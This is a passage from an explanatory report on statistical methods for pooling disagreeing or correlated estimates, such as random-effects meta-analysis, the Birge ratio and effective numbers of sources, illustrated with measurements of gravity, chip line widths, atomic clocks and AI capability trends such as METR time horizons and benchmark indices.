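| Inverse-variance weighting | 4.3 | 4.0 to 4.7 | The one true doubling time, if all stated errors are right |
| Birge ratio | 4.3 | 3.3 to 5.7 | The one true doubling time, if all stated errors are too small by the same factor |
| DerSimonian–Laird | 4.8 | 3.5 to 6.6 | The average of the sources' true values, if τ² is exactly right |
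| Hartung–Knapp | 4.8 | 3.4 to 6.9 | The same average, allowing for the small number of sources |
| Hartung–Knapp with safeguard | 4.8 | 3.1 to 7.5 | The same average, with protection against a low H |
| Prediction interval | 4.8 | 1.4 to 16 | The true value behind one new, comparable source |

The choice of interval matters a great deal in a forecast. The plain interval implies that time horizons will grow by a factor of 35 to 62 over two years. The Hartung–Knapp interval gives 11 to 142, and the prediction interval gives 3 to almost 100,000, which is too wide to be much use for planning. Much of the prediction interval's width comes from having only five sources. If the mean and τ were known to be exactly 4.8 months and 0.34, 95% of the sources' true values would lie between 2.5 and 9.4 months.

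### How often the intervals contain the truth

IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, tested the two main random-effects intervals on simulated medical trials. The average treatment effect was zero, so any interval that excluded zero was wrong. They ran 10,000 syntheses for each combination of settings, varying the number of trials, their sizes and the disagreement among them. In some sets the trials were equally large, and in others some were ten times as large as the rest. The table shows coverage, calculated from their error rates, for I² from 25% to 90%.

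| Number of sources | Coverage of the DerSimonian–Laird interval | Coverage of the Hartung–Knapp interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% to 94% | 91% to 95% |
| 3 | 78% to 94% | 89% to 95% |
| 5 | 85% to 94% | 90% to 95% |
| 10 | 90% to 94% | 91% to 95% |
| 20 | 92% to 94% | 93% to 95% |

With five equally large trials, the Hartung–Knapp interval had almost exactly its stated coverage. It did worst when one trial was much larger than the others. The invented doubling times resemble that case, since their largest stated variance is nine times the smallest. A 95% interval computed from them might therefore have real coverage nearer 90% than 95%, even if the rest of the model were correct.

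Other simulations have found even lower coverage for the standard interval. Veroniki and colleagues cite coverage of 65% for syntheses of two or three studies with an I² of 90%. Such small syntheses are common. IntHout and colleagues cite a survey of 22,453 medical meta-analyses in which the median was three studies.

The choice of interval also affects published conclusions. IntHout and colleagues recalculated 689 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database, a leading collection of medical reviews. The standard method gave a statistically significant result in 315 of them, and 79 of those (a quarter) were no longer significant under Hartung–Knapp. This doesn't prove that the standard method was wrong in those 79 cases, because nobody knows which of the treatments really work.

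Prediction intervals are less reliable. Veroniki and colleagues report a simulation study in which the usual prediction interval had accurate coverage only when I² was above 30% and the studies were of similar size. Coverage fell as low as 78% when the studies disagreed little and differed in size. In the five-source example, the sources disagree a lot but their precisions are very unequal, so even the range of 1.4 to 16 months may have less than 95% coverage.

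### Sixteen measurements of gravity

The gravitational constant, G, sets the strength of the attraction between two masses. Physicists have measured it since the eighteenth century and still disagree about the fourth significant figure. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) analysed 16 results published between 1982 and 2018. Their standard deviation was 4.2 times the typical stated error. Q was 198 on 15 degrees of freedom, and the Birge ratio was 3.6.

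Several teams later found some of what they had missed. One group in China published a value in 1999 without correcting for the air that its weights displaced or for uneven density in the weights. Those two corrections moved the result by more than three times its stated error. Another team found in 2018 that it had miscalculated two effects of a rotating pendulum bob, and nearly doubled its margin. A third had applied the same density correction twice. But these repairs didn't make the measurements agree, since the 16 values already include them. The two newest results, both from the Chinese group and both with a stated error of 0.000078, differ by 0.0003, or 2.7 times their combined error. (These figures, and those below, are in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².)

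The two repairs give different values for G:

| Method | G | Standard error | Weight of the two newest results | Weight of the four least precise results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weighting | 6.67429 | 0.00004 | 47% | 0.8% |
| Birge ratio | 6.67429 | 0.00014 | 47% | 0.8% |
| DerSimonian–Laird | 6.67399 | 0.00025 | 17% | 10% |

The random-effects value is lower than the Birge value by about two of the Birge method's standard errors. Merkatas and colleagues object to the Birge method partly because it gives almost no influence to the four least precise experiments. They also object that both methods penalise a measurement near the centre as heavily as one far from it. Their alternative assigns the measurements probabilistically to two groups and adds a smaller extra variance to one group than to the other. It gives 6.67408 with a standard error of 0.00024.

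In a comparison of 14 ways of combining the same data, any of which a professional statistician might reasonably have chosen, the spread among the answers was about 78% of the typical standard error that the methods gave. An analyst who reports the result of one method therefore leaves out a source of error almost as large as the one she reports.

Bodnar and Eriksson (2021), in *Bayesian model selection*, tested whether the data favour either of the two simpler repairs. They used two measurements of G at a time to set up each model, and compared how well the models accounted for the other 14. The model behind the Birge ratio did better for 107 of the 120 possible pairs, but its average advantage was small, equivalent to odds of about two to one. An earlier comparison that they cite suggests that the random-effects model is safer. Its intervals kept roughly their stated coverage even when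 the Birge model had generated the data, but the Birge method became unreliable when the random-effects model was true.

Bodnar and Eriksson also tested their selection method on simulated data. With only five sources and independent errors, it selected random effects whichever model had produced the data. An analyst with five estimates of a doubling time could not tell from them which model was right, and would have to choose on other grounds. Random effects is the better default because it does less harm when it is the wrong model.

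### Three measurements of a line on a chip

Merkatas and colleagues use the term dark uncertainty, which they credit to Thompson and Ellison, for error that no source reports and that people can detect only by comparing independent results. In *Titanic overconfidence*, Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026) warn that dark uncertainty threatens a plan in semiconductor manufacturing. An industry roadmap sets a target of measuring the width of lines on a chip to within ±0.17 nanometres by 2028, and recommends that manufacturers combine different measurement methods because no single method is likely to reach it.

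Dixson and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology re-examined an earlier comparison of three methods for measuring lines about 13 nanometres wide. Transmission electron microscopy gave 12.9 ± 0.3 nanometres, scanning electron microscopy 13.4 ± 0.2 and X-ray scattering 12.6 ± 0.3, all at 95% coverage. Inverse-variance weighting gives 13.1 ± 0.15, which seems to meet the target. But Q is about 21 on 2 degrees of freedom, so the results differ by more than their stated errors can explain. A random-effects model gives 13.0 ± 0.8, a margin roughly five times as wide as the inverse-variance one and wider than any single method's margin.

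Part of the disagreement may come from how width is defined. A real line isn't a perfect rectangle, so its width depends on the height of the measurement. X-ray scattering also averages over a much larger area than a microscope image does. Each method needs its own physical model to turn a signal into a width, and any of those models may be slightly wrong.

The example also shows how easily a few sources can seem to agree. If the manufacturer had used only transmission microscopy and X-ray scattering, the two results would have seemed consistent and given about 12.75 ± 0.2, a range that excludes the scanning microscope's 13.4. Dixson and colleagues therefore advise analysts who have only a few results to assume that the results are inconsistent unless there is positive evidence that they agree, such as regular checks against a common standard. They also warn against increasing the stated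 errors only until the results pass a consistency test. For the three line widths, adding a variance of 0.25² was enough to pass the Q test, but the estimated between-source variance was 0.5², four times as large.

The paper doesn't reject combining methods. If the methods' errors are independent, they partly cancel as more methods are added. With enough methods, though three are too few, the random-effects margin can become smaller than that of any single method.

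### Objections to the repairs

Trassinelli and Maxton object that the Birge ratio, in its original form, lacks statistical foundations. They also doubt that one common factor suits results from different laboratories, whose errors may be unrelated. Van Aert and Jackson's work on regression provides part of the answer. A standard weighted regression takes the relative sizes of the errors as known and estimates their overall scale from the data. This calculation gives the Birge ratio when applied to the stated errors, and the Hartung–Knapp interval when applied after adding τ².

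Trassinelli and Maxton describe a Bayesian derivation that also supports a common factor, but a larger one. It multiplies the Birge ratio by √((k − 1)/(k − 3)) to allow for uncertainty about the factor itself. For the five doubling times, this raises the factor from 3.9 to 5.5 and widens the interval to 2.9 to 6.4 months. The method therefore has a theoretical basis, provided that all the sources understate their errors by the same factor, as it assumes.

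If the assumption is wrong, widening the interval may not be enough. Trassinelli and Maxton simulated a set of measurements with a true mean of 1, then added one false result at 1.5 whose stated precision was three times that of the others. The Birge method gave 1.166 with a standard error of 0.054, so the true value was still three standard errors away. Their own method, which treats each stated error as a lower limit on the real one, gave 1.018 with a standard error of 0.047. However, it was too cautious on consistent data, where its standard error was about twice that of the plain formula.

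The main weakness of random effects is that τ² is hard to estimate precisely from a few sources. The five doubling times give τ = 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.82 by a standard method. For the three line widths, Dixson and colleagues report 0.5 nanometres, with an interval of 0.2 to 1.3. Even with 16 measurements of G, different estimators gave values of τ from 0.00056 to 0.00235. The usual estimators also depend on an approximation to the behaviour of Q that works poorly when the studies themselves are small or medium-sized (Bakbergenuly, Hoaglin and Kulinskaya, 2019, *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analysis*).

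The choice of estimator for τ² affects the prediction interval more than the interval for the average. Mandel–Paule, another common estimator, sets τ² so that H is exactly 1. For the five doubling times, it gives τ = 0.27 instead of 0.34. The Hartung–Knapp interval for the average hardly changes, from 3.4–6.9 months to 3.3–6.9 months, because H had already compensated for most of the difference. The prediction interval has no such correction and shrinks from 1.4–16 months to 1.8–13 months. An analyst with five sources can therefore report the interval for the average with some confidence, but should treat the prediction interval as a rough indication. Plain weighting wouldn't avoid the problem, because it sets τ to zero, which these data rule out.

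In medicine, researchers have used thousands of past meta-analyses to work out how large τ² usually is for different kinds of treatment and outcome. A Bayesian analysis can use those findings as a prior (a starting assumption, stated as probabilities). Veroniki and colleagues report that such priors are especially useful when there are few studies, although the result then depends heavily on the prior. To do the same for AI trends, an analyst would need a comparable record of how much past estimates disagreed.

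Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung-Knapp modification for random-effects meta-analysis*, point out that H varies greatly by chance when sources are few, so the Hartung–Knapp correction's effect on any one synthesis is hard to predict. If the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ² is negative and the analyst sets it to zero, H is always below 1. The correction then shrinks the standard error just when the sources show no disagreement beyond their stated errors, which may be due to chance. Jackson and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the correction may be a suitable replacement for the standard random-effects method. They advise analysts to report the standard interval as well, so that readers can see whether the correction has made the result look more precise.

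Another complaint is that random effects gives weak studies too much influence. In the example, it triples the share of the weight given to the source with the largest stated error. In medicine, this can make the average worse, because small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so the published small trials tend to overstate effects.

A source with a hidden error of around 34% becomes only slightly more reliable when its sampling error falls from 12% to 5%, and the more even weights reflect that. But the model adds the same τ² to every source, whether its method is careful or careless, so the weights don't reflect the quality of the methods. An analyst who has reasons to distrust a source must account for them separately.

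Veroniki and colleagues describe a compromise by Masayuki Henmi and John Copas. It keeps the inverse-variance weights, which favour large studies, but calculates the standard error as if the random-effects model were true. In its simplest form, it gives 4.3 months for the example, with an interval of 2.9 to 6.5. The full method did better than Hartung–Knapp in simulations with more than ten studies, but worse with fewer. The method suits a synthesis whose small sources are probably biased. It would be a mistake to use it if the source with the smallest stated error is less precise than stated, because that source would keep 54% of the weight.

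None of the repairs explains why the sources disagree. Dixson and colleagues recommend that analysts look for the reason first, by going back to each source's list of errors and correcting what they can, and then use random effects for whatever disagreement remains. The order matters for the five doubling times. Three are between 3.5 and 4.5 months, two are between 6 and 7, and the random-effects mean of 4.8 falls between the two groups. If the three faster estimates cover a more recent period, the analyst should report two doubling times instead of an average that describes neither period.

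## When sources share the same error

The Birge ratio and the random-effects model widen an interval only to the extent that the sources disagree. Sources that all err in the same direction can agree closely and still be wrong, in which case neither method accounts for the shared error.

Three atomic clocks in Boulder, Colorado, show how a shared error can go unnoticed. In *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸*, Aeppli, Arthur-Dworschack and colleagues (2026) measured the frequency ratios between aluminium, ytterbium and strontium clocks and checked them against values from 2021. Both ratios involving strontium had changed by about 14 combined standard errors, but the aluminium–ytterbium ratio had changed by only 2.4. The error was probably in the strontium clock or the network that linked it to the others, and the team suspects the 2021 measurements more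 than the new ones. Comparing the 2021 ratios with one another would not have exposed an error in the strontium frequency, because such an error would have changed both strontium ratios by the same proportion and left all three ratios consistent.

### Five estimates that agree

Suppose five studies put the doubling time of AI time horizons at 3.9, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.5 months, each with a standard error of 10%. The first three share one set of test tasks, and the last two share another. The weighted mean is 4.2 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 4.6. Q is 1.1, well below the average of 4 expected from independent sources, so the estimate of τ² is zero and the Birge ratio does not widen the interval.

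Cochran's Q measures how much sources disagree, so it can't detect an error they all share. Positively correlated errors lower it on average. If k sources have equal standard errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, Q averages (k − 1)(1 − ρ) instead of k − 1. With five sources and ρ = 0.5, that is 2 instead of 4. But a low Q doesn't prove that the sources share an error, since five independent sources would have a Q of 2 or less about 26% of the time.

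### The effective number of sources

To see how much the sources are worth together, split each source's error into a part that all of them share, with variance c², and a part of its own, with variance u². Each source's total variance is s² = c² + u², and the correlation between any two errors is the shared fraction, ρ = c²/s². Averaging n sources shrinks the separate parts but leaves the shared part as it was:

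variance of the average = c² + u²/n = (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent sources would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources, which is how many independent sources would be as informative as the correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The term 1 + (n − 1)ρ is the same factor that inflates the variance of a test score when several questions concern one document. Five sources at ρ = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent sources. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so sources at ρ = 0.5 can never count as more than two, however many there are.

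| Correlation of errors | 3 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | 40 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.95 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

The idea goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) called the result surprising and said that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

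An analyst who ignores the correlation between sources becomes more overconfident with every source she adds. At ρ = 0.5, her "95%" interval from five sources contains the true value only 74% of the time. With 40 sources, this falls to 33%, because the standard error she calculates keeps shrinking after the real one has almost stopped.

Correlations this high are common among professional forecasters. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied a quarterly survey of American economists that began in 1968 and has had about 40 participants since 1990. The forecasters' errors correlated at 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead they forecast. In forecasts for the nearest quarter, 40 forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones on growth and 1.7 on inflation. Averaging five forecasters rather than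 using one cut the mean squared error for inflation by 34%, and averaging 15 cut it by 39%. Diebold and colleagues also proved that, even when correlations differ between pairs, the formula gives the typical result for a group of any size if ρ is the average covariance divided by the average variance.

### When the best weight is negative

If the sources differ in precision as well, the best weights can be strange. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, gives the formula for two sources (BLUE stands for best linear unbiased estimate). If the more precise source has standard error s₁ and the noisier one s₂, then:

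weight of the noisier source = (s₁² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² − 2ρs₁s₂ + s₂²)

With standard errors of 1 and 2 months and a correlation of 0.7, the less precise source gets a weight of (1 − 1.4) / (1 − 2.8 + 4), or −0.18, and the more precise source gets 1.18. If the more precise estimate is 5 months and the other is 7, the combined estimate is 4.6 months, which is lower than either.

The negative weight on the noisier source is correct. At this correlation, when the precise source is a month too high, the noisier one is on average 1.4 months too high. If the noisier source is above the precise one, that suggests both are too high, so the best estimate is below both. In general, the noisier source's weight is negative when ρ exceeds s₁/s₂, which is 0.5 here.

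Practitioners distrust such weights because the answer depends heavily on ρ, which they seldom know. The table shows the results of assuming various correlations when the real one is 0.7.

| Assumed ρ | Weight of the noisier source | Combined estimate (months) | Claimed standard error | Real standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.4 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
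| 0.9 | −0.57 | 3.9 | 0.74 | 1.12 |
| 1 | −1 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.55 |

Here, assuming complete correlation produces a combined estimate two months below the better source's, with no uncertainty at all, even though the assumption sounds cautious. Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, warn particle physicists about this problem. Physicists often assume that errors of method are fully correlated between experiments, and this often leads to negative weights. Valassi and Chierici treat negative weights as a sign that the correlations are very high and that analysts must assess those correlations with extreme care, but they don't reject such weights outright.

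Economists face the same problem when they combine forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, traces these optimal weights to work by Bates and Granger in 1969. Many analysts forbid negative weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that this amounts to combining the forecasts as if they had smaller variances and covariances than the ones estimated. In the example, it means relying on the precise source alone, as if ρ were 0.5, which raises the real standard error only from 0.96 to 1.00. When sources are about equally precise, a plain average avoids the problem, and Clemen (1989) found in a review of two decades of research that simple averaging often improved forecasts dramatically.

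### Three AI models and 568 questions

AI models are now sources too, because people ask them for forecasts and may consult several for a second opinion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested how independent such opinions are. It used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, all of which had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each gave a probability for every question. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

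Across the three pairs of models, errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Some models may have learned the outcomes in training, so Spiro recalculated without the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with great confidence, and the mean correlation was 0.78. Spiro puts the effective number of models at about 1.3, but the standard formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.2.

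This figure fairly measures how little averaging the three models gains, but it overstates how similar their opinions are. Every model's error is measured against the same outcome, so the errors tend to correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If two forecasters who know nothing scatter their answers independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of ten points, and half the questions resolve yes, their errors will correlate at 0.96. The economists' errors have a similar component, since an unforeseeable surprise makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. Spiro contrasts the models with human crowds, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research. The much higher figures for economists suggest that this contrast depends heavily on the kind of question and the measure of error.

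The correlation of 0.77 also leaves out any bias the models share, because its calculation subtracts each model's average error. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points, so averaging their estimates still leaves a bias of 11 points.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) addresses part of the objection about outcomes. When 15 small models estimated numerical quantities, their average errors on each question were correlated across models at 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. The correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69 after adjusting for the general tendency of errors to vary with the size of the true answer. At a correlation of 0.65, 15 models provide about as much information as 1.5 models with independent errors. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors,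 but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers made little difference. Asking one model the same question repeatedly helps even less than asking several models, because it averages out the model's random variation but not its typical error on that question.

More accurate models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which excludes agreement that arises only because both are often right. This agreement was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. When sources share errors, a majority vote can be worse than a single source. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of test questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.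 At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. One study used 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' later answers (a correlation of 0.20), but both were also moving towards the truth. After controlling for that, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so people elsewhere may defer to AI more.

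The other study compared human and model biases across five topics. The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation afterwards was −0.28. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data. Five topics are very few to support this, and the change between the periods was not statistically significant. If the inference is right, though, an AI forecast is a poor independent check on a human one, even when the human has never consulted a model.

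### Overlaps in the evidence about AI

Estimates of AI progress often share data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). Epoch AI, a research group, uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, so the paper and the index are not independent sources. One of the 38 benchmarks is GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A synthesis that combined the paper's scale with a trend in GPQA scores would count those questions twice.

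The scale also overlaps with METR's work in a less obvious way. To make their scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues converted it into time horizons by fitting a line to METR's own, and obtained a doubling time of about five months. If METR had overestimated the horizons of the newest models, the line would be too steep and the converted doubling time too short. The two doubling times would then agree partly because both rely on METR's horizons, even though the benchmark scores are separate evidence.

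When METR revised its estimates in January 2026, it kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, updated 53 tasks and added 73 new ones. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which is within the earlier interval of 129 to 211. But METR cautions that the interval describes how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas these two sets overlap substantially.

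By a rough calculation that counts every task equally, the errors of the two estimates correlate at about 0.8, or 0.5 if the updated tasks count as new. If the estimates were independent, the gap between their doubling times would be an unremarkable 1.4 combined standard errors. With the overlap, it is two to three standard errors, because estimates that share tasks should differ less. Shared data therefore makes disagreement more informative, even though it makes agreement less reassuring. METR explains the gap by saying that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The old and new doubling times for the trend since 2019 are both 196 days, but the new calculation reuses the old horizons for the three earliest models.

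Forecasters can rely on the same evidence even when they don't share a dataset. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) analyses experts whose opinions are correlated because they have seen the same information. Suppose ten forecasters all start from METR's chart and then adjust for what they know themselves. If the chart contributes as much error variance to each forecast as the forecaster's own judgement does, the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, and the ten forecasts count as about 1.8 independent ones. An analyst would have to ask each forecaster what evidence they used, because their names and employers would not reveal the overlap.

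### Remedies and their limits

The most complete remedy is a covariance matrix, a table of every source's variance and every pair's shared variance. The analyst uses it to compute the best weights. This works well when researchers know what their results have in common. Aeppli and colleagues, for example, publish the correlations between their three clock ratios, which range from −0.74 to 0.39. But five sources have ten pairs and 20 sources have 190, and the analyst can't work out any of these correlations from a single set of estimates. The economists' correlations came from decades of forecasts with known outcomes, and there is no such record for evidence about AI.

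Sorting the sources into families reduces the number of unknowns. A family is a group of sources with the same data, method or authors, and a multilevel model gives each family an error of its own:

estimate i in family j = μ + fⱼ + uᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

This is the random-effects model with one extra term, fⱼ, for the error that family j's members share. The model estimates the variance of the family errors from how much the families differ. With two or three families, that estimate is very uncertain.

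Cluster-robust standard errors can be calculated without modelling the correlations within a family. Larry Hedges, Elizabeth Tipton and Matthew Johnson adapted them to meta-analysis in 2010. The calculation is like the one for test questions grouped by document, with weighted sources in place of questions and families in place of documents. Sources in the same family may be correlated in any way, but the families must be independent, and there must be enough families.

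The five agreeing estimates come from only two sets of tasks, so they form two families, with averages of 4.1 and 4.4 months. Treating each family as one source gives a mean of 4.2 months. With two sources, the multiplier from Student's t distribution is 12.7, which gives an interval of 2.6 to 7.0 months. But two families are too few for any method that relies on the differences between them. If the averages had happened to coincide, the same calculation would have given an interval of zero width.

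Counting families instead of papers is still useful, even without a formula. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) applied this approach to models that forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States, sorting 58 models into 20 clusters. One cluster contained 14 models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.86, so together they provided little more information than one model would. The combined forecast was 34% better than a simple baseline. If the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, it would have been 97% better. The hard part is deciding where one family ends, since two teams with different tasks may still rely on the same guesses about how long people take to complete a task.

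When nobody can estimate ρ, an analyst can try a range of values and report how the result changes. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* had already found the combined distribution to be quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. For the five agreeing estimates, the results are:

| Assumed ρ | Effective number of sources | 95% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|
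| 0 | 5 | 3.8 to 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 to 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.5 to 5.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 to 5.1 |

Because these sources have equal standard errors, complete correlation is the most cautious assumption, unlike in the example with the negative weight. But even then, the combined interval can't be wider than that of a single source, so the table assumes that each source's 10% margin already includes the shared error. If all five studies relied on human task times with errors that could shift the doubling time by 20%, and none had allowed for this, even the interval in the last row would be too narrow.

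The analyst then has to add the shared error after averaging, so that more sources can't shrink it. The independent errors give the mean a standard error of 4.5%. Adding a shared error of 20% raises this to √(4.5² + 20²) = 20.5%, so the interval becomes 2.8 to 6.3 months. The original interval implied that time horizons would grow by a factor of 38 to 76 over two years, whereas this one implies 14 to about 375. The 20% is a judgement, but so is leaving it out, which assumes the shared error is zero.

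New evidence helps most when it doesn't share the errors of the existing evidence. Suppose an analyst has one source with a standard error of 1 month. Adding a second source with the same standard error, whose errors correlate with the first at 0.8, would reduce the combined standard error to 0.95 months. Adding an independent source with a standard error of 2 months instead would reduce it further, to 0.89 months.

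## Different measures of capability and different models of the trend

A weighted average needs sources that estimate the same quantity, or at least closely related ones. Physicists who measure the gravitational constant can assume this, but nobody has defined AI capability independently of the tests that measure it, and models improve at very different rates on different tests. In July 2025, METR compared time horizons on nine benchmarks and found doubling times from 2.5 to 17 months.

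Sources can also use one name for different quantities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for AI work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, far more than any margin of error METR reports for a single model. Benchmark tasks are self-contained and everyday research is messier, so an average of the two figures would not give the time horizon for either kind of work.

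Even on one set of tasks, an 80% horizon has two reasonable definitions. It can be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks that long. The second is shorter because a few unusually hard tasks pull the success rate down. One reanalysis of METR's data gave a leading model of late 2025 a horizon of about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second, compared with 42 minutes by METR's own method.

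### One scale for many benchmarks

The common scale that Ho and colleagues built for 179 models and 38 benchmarks is an attempt to turn many measures into one. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark's scores rise with capability. σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's success curve, so a model scores 50% when C equals D. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, GPT-5 (capability 2.65) would score 88% and the original GPT-4 (capability 1.60) would score 23%.

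Ho and colleagues fit all the values of C, D and α at once, so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to 1,324 real ones, which cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Two models that were never evaluated on the same benchmark still get comparable values if other models were evaluated on both of their benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues give one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1.

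On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 that reflects how the models scatter around the trend line. The slope also varied with the choice of benchmarks, from 0.43 to 0.64 across random selections. If both were 95% ranges for independent errors, together they would give roughly 0.40 to 0.70. By the paper's formula for converting the scale into time horizons, 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling time of 4.1 months, somewhat shorter than the five months Ho and colleagues quote.

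Predictions based on one number per model account for an average of 71% of the variation within benchmarks that have more than 25 scores. The common scale also predicts METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks do (R² of 0.85, against a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data). But some of the errors differ by developer. Claude models score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do the reverse.

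The weights are partly accidental too. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the method would count it twice, even though the questions and answers hadn't changed.

### Two tests that disagree

Whether one number is enough depends on the test. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied two tests to the scores on a public leaderboard from July 2026. Four of its twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. Zhu asked whether these four measure anything that a general index misses, using the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve. (A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort.)

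The structural test used factor analysis, a method for finding hidden variables (factors) that could explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Zhu kept a factor only if it was stronger than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The first factor's strength was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, but the second's was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By this rule there is one capability, and the economic benchmarks don't form a separate factor.

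The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A single average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81%, and the interval for the reduction in error excluded zero. The other eight benchmarks showed a similar gain. The result holds for the linear methods, which predicted best, but methods based on decision trees did better with the single average.

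The two tests set different standards. A second factor has to be strong enough to stand out from noise in only 96 rows of data, whereas a little extra information can measurably improve a prediction. Both results are consistent with one dominant general factor and some smaller but real differences.

Newer models are better at almost everything, and release date alone explains about half of the variation in the general factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the interval for the change runs from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. The index may therefore be more useful for tracking progress over several years than for choosing between two models released in the same month.

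### Pooling or reporting separately

The case for pooling is strongest for long trends. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score near the maximum, so no single test covers the whole period. An index also reduces the effect of any one test's flaws, and Zhu's 77% figure suggests that it loses little for questions about general progress.

Separate reporting is better when a decision depends on a particular ability, or when the tests in the index lean towards one kind of task. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in several measures and found it in three, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hardest on these fields, partly because a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had only about one year of data from before reasoning models, so there was little power to detect one.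 An index made mostly of programming and mathematics tests would show faster progress than people would notice in work without checkable answers.

An analyst can report both the random-effects mean, to describe progress across domains, and the between-source variance, to show how far one domain may depart from that mean. An average doubling time of about six months is a poor guide to a domain whose own doubling time might be 2.5 months or 17 months.

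### METR's record of doubling times

METR's estimates show how much the period and the tasks matter, even when one organisation uses one basic method throughout.

| Published | Period | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | Original 170 | 207 days (about 7 months) | 166 to 240 days |
| March 2025 | From 2024 | Original 170 | About 4 months | – |
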